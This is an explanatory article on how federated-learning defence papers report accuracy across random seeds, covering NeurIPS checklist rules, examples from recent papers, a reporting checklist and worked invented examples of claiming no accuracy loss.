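Readers can check a claim that a defence causes no accuracy loss only if the study reports each seed's no-attack accuracy with and without the defence, the settings those runs shared, and an interval for the difference in accuracy. Several recent federated learning papers report far less, which NeurIPS rules allow.

### What the NeurIPS checklist asks

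The checklist that authors attach to NeurIPS submissions asks whether the paper reports "error bars suitably and correctly defined" or other information about statistical significance. The guidelines for this question ask authors to name what varied between runs, explain how they calculated the error bars, and say whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. They don't ask for the number of runs, so a "±" from two runs is enough for a "yes". They also don't mention claims that two methods are equally good, which need a margin.

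Authors may also answer "no". NeurIPS (2022) called this "perfectly acceptable" with a proper justification, such as the amount of computing that error bars would require. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers of papers on evaluations and datasets that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection, because authors should not be penalised for being open about limitations. This is a sensible way to encourage honest answers, but it means that acceptance at the conference is not evidence that the authors repeated their runs.

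According to Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, the 2021 checklist had a single line on statistics, which asked about error bars over repeated runs with different seeds. Recht finds that reasonable, since it shows whether training is stable or wildly variable, but objects to the longer rules that followed. A blog post, *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025), replies that critics of the checklist offer no other way to keep claims in line with evidence. It also criticises papers in which nobody can tell what the error bars represent. Reporting the accuracy of every run would largely satisfy both sides, because it needs no statistical analysis and readers wouldn't have to work out what an error bar means.

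### How recent papers answer

Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Dataset Simulation*, answer "no" because repeated runs would take too much computation, although they did use three seeds to compare aggregation methods. They compare ways of dividing a dataset among simulated clients, and in preliminary runs the variation between seeds was much smaller than the gaps between their methods. That is a good reason not to repeat runs when the gaps are large, but it would not support a claim that a defence causes no loss of accuracy, where the gap is about as small as the noise.

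Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025), in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, also answer "no", and acknowledge the lack of repeated training runs as a limitation. *FedGraM* (2025), which proposes a defence against untargeted attacks, states only that it provides no error bars. *MARS* (2025), which proposes a backdoor defence, answers that it used the same random seed for every defence to make the comparison fair. Sharing a seed is half of a paired design, but estimating how much the difference between defences would change with another seed requires repeating the comparison with more seeds.

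*FEDADAVR* (Howlader, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method for federations in which very few clients take part in each round. Most of its experiments used one seed, some used two and a few used three. Its CIFAR-10 table therefore gives a "±" for some accuracies but not others, and readers can't tell whether a given "±" comes from two runs or three.

Palit (2025) gives the fullest account of seeds in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, which tests a defence that learns during training how far to trust each client. Palit lists five seeds for each experiment and states that a seed fixes the partition, the choice of clients, the initial weights, the order of the batches and any randomness in the attack. But the paper lacks the undefended baseline that a no-loss claim needs, because the experiment it calls "baseline" has the defence on and 20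 per cent malicious clients. For that experiment, the main text reports an accuracy of 65.32 per cent from a single run, while an appendix reports an average of 62.27 ± 2.01 per cent over five seeds.

These papers are examples and don't show how common each practice is. Khan and colleagues' survey of 50 defence papers did not count repeats, and no other survey seems to have counted them.

### A reporting list

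| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| All four cells for every defence: on and off, with and without the attack | Attack impact alone does not show how much accuracy the defence itself loses. |
| An undefended baseline rerun in the same code | A baseline copied from another paper includes the effect of every difference in set-up. |
| The assumed number of attackers in the no-attack runs | It can determine how much honest data the rule discards. |
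| The accuracy for every seed | Readers can recalculate the spread and the paired differences, and can see any collapse. |
| What changed between runs, especially whether the partition did | New partitions can cause several times as much variation as new training seeds. |
| The number of runs and the meaning of "±" | With five runs, the standard deviation is 2.2 times the standard error. |
| The scoring round or rounds, fixed in advance | Choosing the best round afterwards favours methods whose accuracy swings. |
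| The settings tried for each method and the rule for choosing among them | The method with more tuning gains an advantage. |
| Every failed run, and the definition of a failure | Leaving out collapses hides instability. |
| Versions of the software, the type of hardware and any deterministic settings | The same seed can give a different result on another system. |
| Paired differences with an interval, and a margin fixed in advance | The interval shows which losses remain possible, and the margin shows which would matter. |

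Some of this is long established elsewhere. In its *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021), the computational-linguistics conference NAACL asked for the exact number of runs, the range tried for each hyperparameter, the method of choosing among the values, and the computing infrastructure.

A study should assume the same number of attackers in its no-attack runs as in its attacked runs, because the operator of a real server doesn't know that every client is honest. With ten clients and two assumed attackers, Tusar and Sazid's defence, RepGuard, keeps only the six clients it rates most trustworthy, so it would discard four honest clients in every round of a no-attack run. If the study assumed no attackers, RepGuard would discard none, and the run would show little about how much deploying it lowers benign accuracy.

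One entry in Howlader and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table shows why readers need the result for every seed. On a Dirichlet split, ordinary averaging scores 35.4 ± 25.4 per cent, while two closely related methods score about 60. If the entry comes from two runs and the "±" is a standard deviation calculated by dividing by the number of runs, the runs ended at 10.0 and 60.8 per cent. Guessing gives 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, so in that case one run probably collapsed and the other did as well as the related methods. If the standard deviation was instead calculated by dividing by one less than the number of runs, the results were 17.4 and 53.4, which is harder to explain. Printing both results would have removed the doubt. If they were 10.0 and 60.8, readers would also have seen that a method scoring 60 on this split may only be more stable than averaging, not reliably 25 points better.

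Under the NeurIPS guidelines, a study may report one-sigma error bars if it labels them as such. Authors who have not verified that their errors are normally distributed should preferably describe a bar as two-sigma rather than as a 96 per cent confidence interval. With few runs, the 96 per cent figure would be wrong even if the errors were normally distributed, because two standard errors either side of the mean give an interval of only about 88 per cent for five runs and 82 per cent for three.

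### The same result written badly and well

The invented defence from the start of this account had an average benign accuracy of 79.2 per cent, against 80.0 for the undefended baseline. These are invented results for five pairs of runs behind those averages:

| Pair | Undefended (%) | Defended (%) | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3 | 79.1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 79.4 | 78.2 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 80.1 | 79.6 | −0.5 |
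| 4 | 80.5 | 79.1 | −1.4 |
| 5 | 80.7 | 80.0 | −0.7 |
| Mean | 80.0 | 79.2 | −0.8 |

A bad report might use only the first pair:

> Without attacks, our defence reaches 79.1% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for FedAvg. It therefore causes no loss of accuracy.

Both numbers are correct, but the conclusion is wrong. If the experimenter had happened to use the fourth seed, the gap to explain would have been 1.4 pp.

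A good report of the same experiment could read:

> Without attackers, the defence lowered mean accuracy from 80.0% to 79.2% over five pairs of runs, a loss of 0.8 pp (95% interval 0.2 to 1.4 pp). The two runs in each pair shared a data partition, initial weights and client selection, all of which we drew anew for each pair. In all defended runs, the server assumed that two of the ten clients were attackers. Each score is the mean of the last ten evaluations, as planned before the runs. No run collapsed. We also set a margin of 0.5 pp in advance, but five pairs are too few to show whether the loss exceeds it. Under attack, the defence raised mean accuracy from 52.0% to 76.0%.

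The table of pairs, the tuning details and the software versions can go in an appendix.

Pairing matters here because the separate 95 per cent intervals for the two averages overlap (79.2 to 80.8 for the undefended runs and 78.4 to 80.0 for the defended ones), but the interval for the paired difference excludes zero. *Error bars*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, makes the same point about comparing two models on the same test cases, where one can be sure which is better without knowing precisely how good either is.

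### Wording for three outcomes

The next table gives suggested wording for three invented results, each with a margin of 0.5 pp. Each result is tested against the margin using its 90 per cent interval.

| Outcome | Difference and interval (pp) | Acceptable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Loss shown | −0.8 (95%: −1.4 to −0.2) | "The defence lowered benign accuracy by 0.8 pp in this configuration (95% interval 0.2 to 1.4)." |
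| Loss beyond the margin ruled out | −0.1 (90%: −0.3 to +0.1) | "Any loss of benign accuracy in this configuration was smaller than our margin of 0.5 pp (90% interval for the difference −0.3 to +0.1)." |
| Undecided | −0.3 (90%: −0.9 to +0.3) | "These runs do not settle whether the defence lowers benign accuracy by more than 0.5 pp. They are evidence against a loss above 0.9 pp." |

A precise experiment can produce the first two outcomes together, for example by showing a loss of 0.2 pp and ruling out a loss of 0.5 pp. The study should then report both.

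In the undecided case, the data would not support "preserves accuracy", and "no significant loss" would be true but would mislead most readers. Tusar and Sazid describe differences with p-values of about 0.06 to 0.08 as trends, which is more cautious than claiming an effect. But a "trend" indicates only a direction, and an interval would also show how large or small the difference might be.

### Reading a table that has no error bars

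Suppose a paper reports 72.4 per cent for plain averaging and 71.9 for its defence, with no attack and no error bars. The reader should check that both figures come from the paper's own code and that neither run included malicious clients. If so, the reader can judge the 0.5-point gap using a standard deviation from a similar experiment. Two independent single runs of one configuration will differ by more than 2.8 standard deviations only about 5 per cent of the time.

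| Similar experiment | Standard deviation between runs (pp) | Gap that chance alone exceeds 5% of the time (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all of CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ten clients with strongly skewed data, same partition | 2 | 5.5 |
| The same federation, new partition for each run | 7 | 20 |

If the paper used ten strongly skewed clients and one partition, its gap of 0.5 percentage points is compatible with a true difference anywhere from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 5. For averages of n runs, the reader can divide the gaps in the last column by √n. Using the same seed for both runs in a comparison may narrow the range further, but the reader can't tell by how much unless the study repeats the paired runs.

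Some papers contain repeats that their authors don't point out. The complete method often appears once in the main results and again in an ablation study, where researchers remove its parts one at a time. Palit reports the default configuration four times. The seeds 42 to 46 gave 61.48 ± 4.09 per cent in one experiment and 61.44 ± 4.18 in another. A different list of five seeds gave 62.27 ± 2.01 and 62.33 ± 2.00. Rerunning the same seeds thus hardly changed the average, while changing the list halved the standard deviation. A reader who saw only the second list would have thought the experiment twice as repeatable as the first list suggests. (The difference between the two lists is itself well within what chance can produce with five runs each.)

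Noise also shows up as irregular changes in results that should vary smoothly. Palit made the clients' data more alike by raising the Dirichlet α from 0.5 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, and average accuracy was 61.4, 63.2, 61.4 and 64.5 per cent. The dip at 0.7 has no obvious cause, so the five-run averages were probably still uncertain by a percentage point or two. A difference of that size between two defences in the same paper would be weak evidence that one is more accurate.

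Agreement across datasets can make up for some of the missing information, as it did in Fang and colleagues' 48 comparisons. If neither the size nor the consistency of the accuracy gaps shows whether the defence loses accuracy, the claim of no loss is undecided rather than false, since missing error bars are not evidence of a loss.

### When repeats cost too much

The objection that repeated runs take too much computing time is serious. In Howlader and colleagues' hardest CIFAR-10 setting, where each client held only one class, ordinary averaging took 166 seconds per round and 1,396 rounds to reach 45 per cent accuracy. One run therefore took 2.7 days, and five pairs of runs would take almost four weeks on one such machine. For large language models, repeating the whole training is often infeasible. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports single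 runs for this reason and checks instead that the same trends appear with different model sizes, numbers of machines and amounts of local training. Such checks support a general trend but can't establish a small difference in any one setting.

Many studies could repeat their runs if they tested fewer settings. Howlader and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table has room for 246 accuracies, from 41 combinations of method and settings on six splits. Ten pairs of runs for one comparison would take 20 runs, about 8 per cent of that number. Much of the table serves to tune the new method, which is a legitimate use of computing time, but a study that claims no loss of accuracy should reserve some of that time for testing the claim.

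A study should repeat its undefended no-attack runs first, because every defence can share them and their spread helps readers interpret the single runs elsewhere. It should then repeat the defended no-attack runs on the same seeds. If the study can repeat only one setting, a strongly skewed split is usually the best choice, since robust rules are most likely to lose accuracy there and single runs are least reliable. Repeats of the attacked runs can come later if the defence makes a difference of tens of points, unless the attack succeeds only some of the time.

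*Aspis* (2021), which proposes a defence for distributed training, is an early example of a study that repeated only some of its experiments because of the computation they required. It reran one attack with two seeds, at two different numbers of attackers. The two seeds gave almost identical accuracy for its own method but were enough to expose unstable training in some of the competing methods. All these runs included an attack, so they cannot be used to estimate the spread of the no-attack baseline.

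A group with the resources for only one run per cell can still publish the accuracies, but it should state that each comes from a single run and should not claim that the defence causes no loss. Limited resources are a fair reason for having no error bars, but one pair of runs is still weak evidence.
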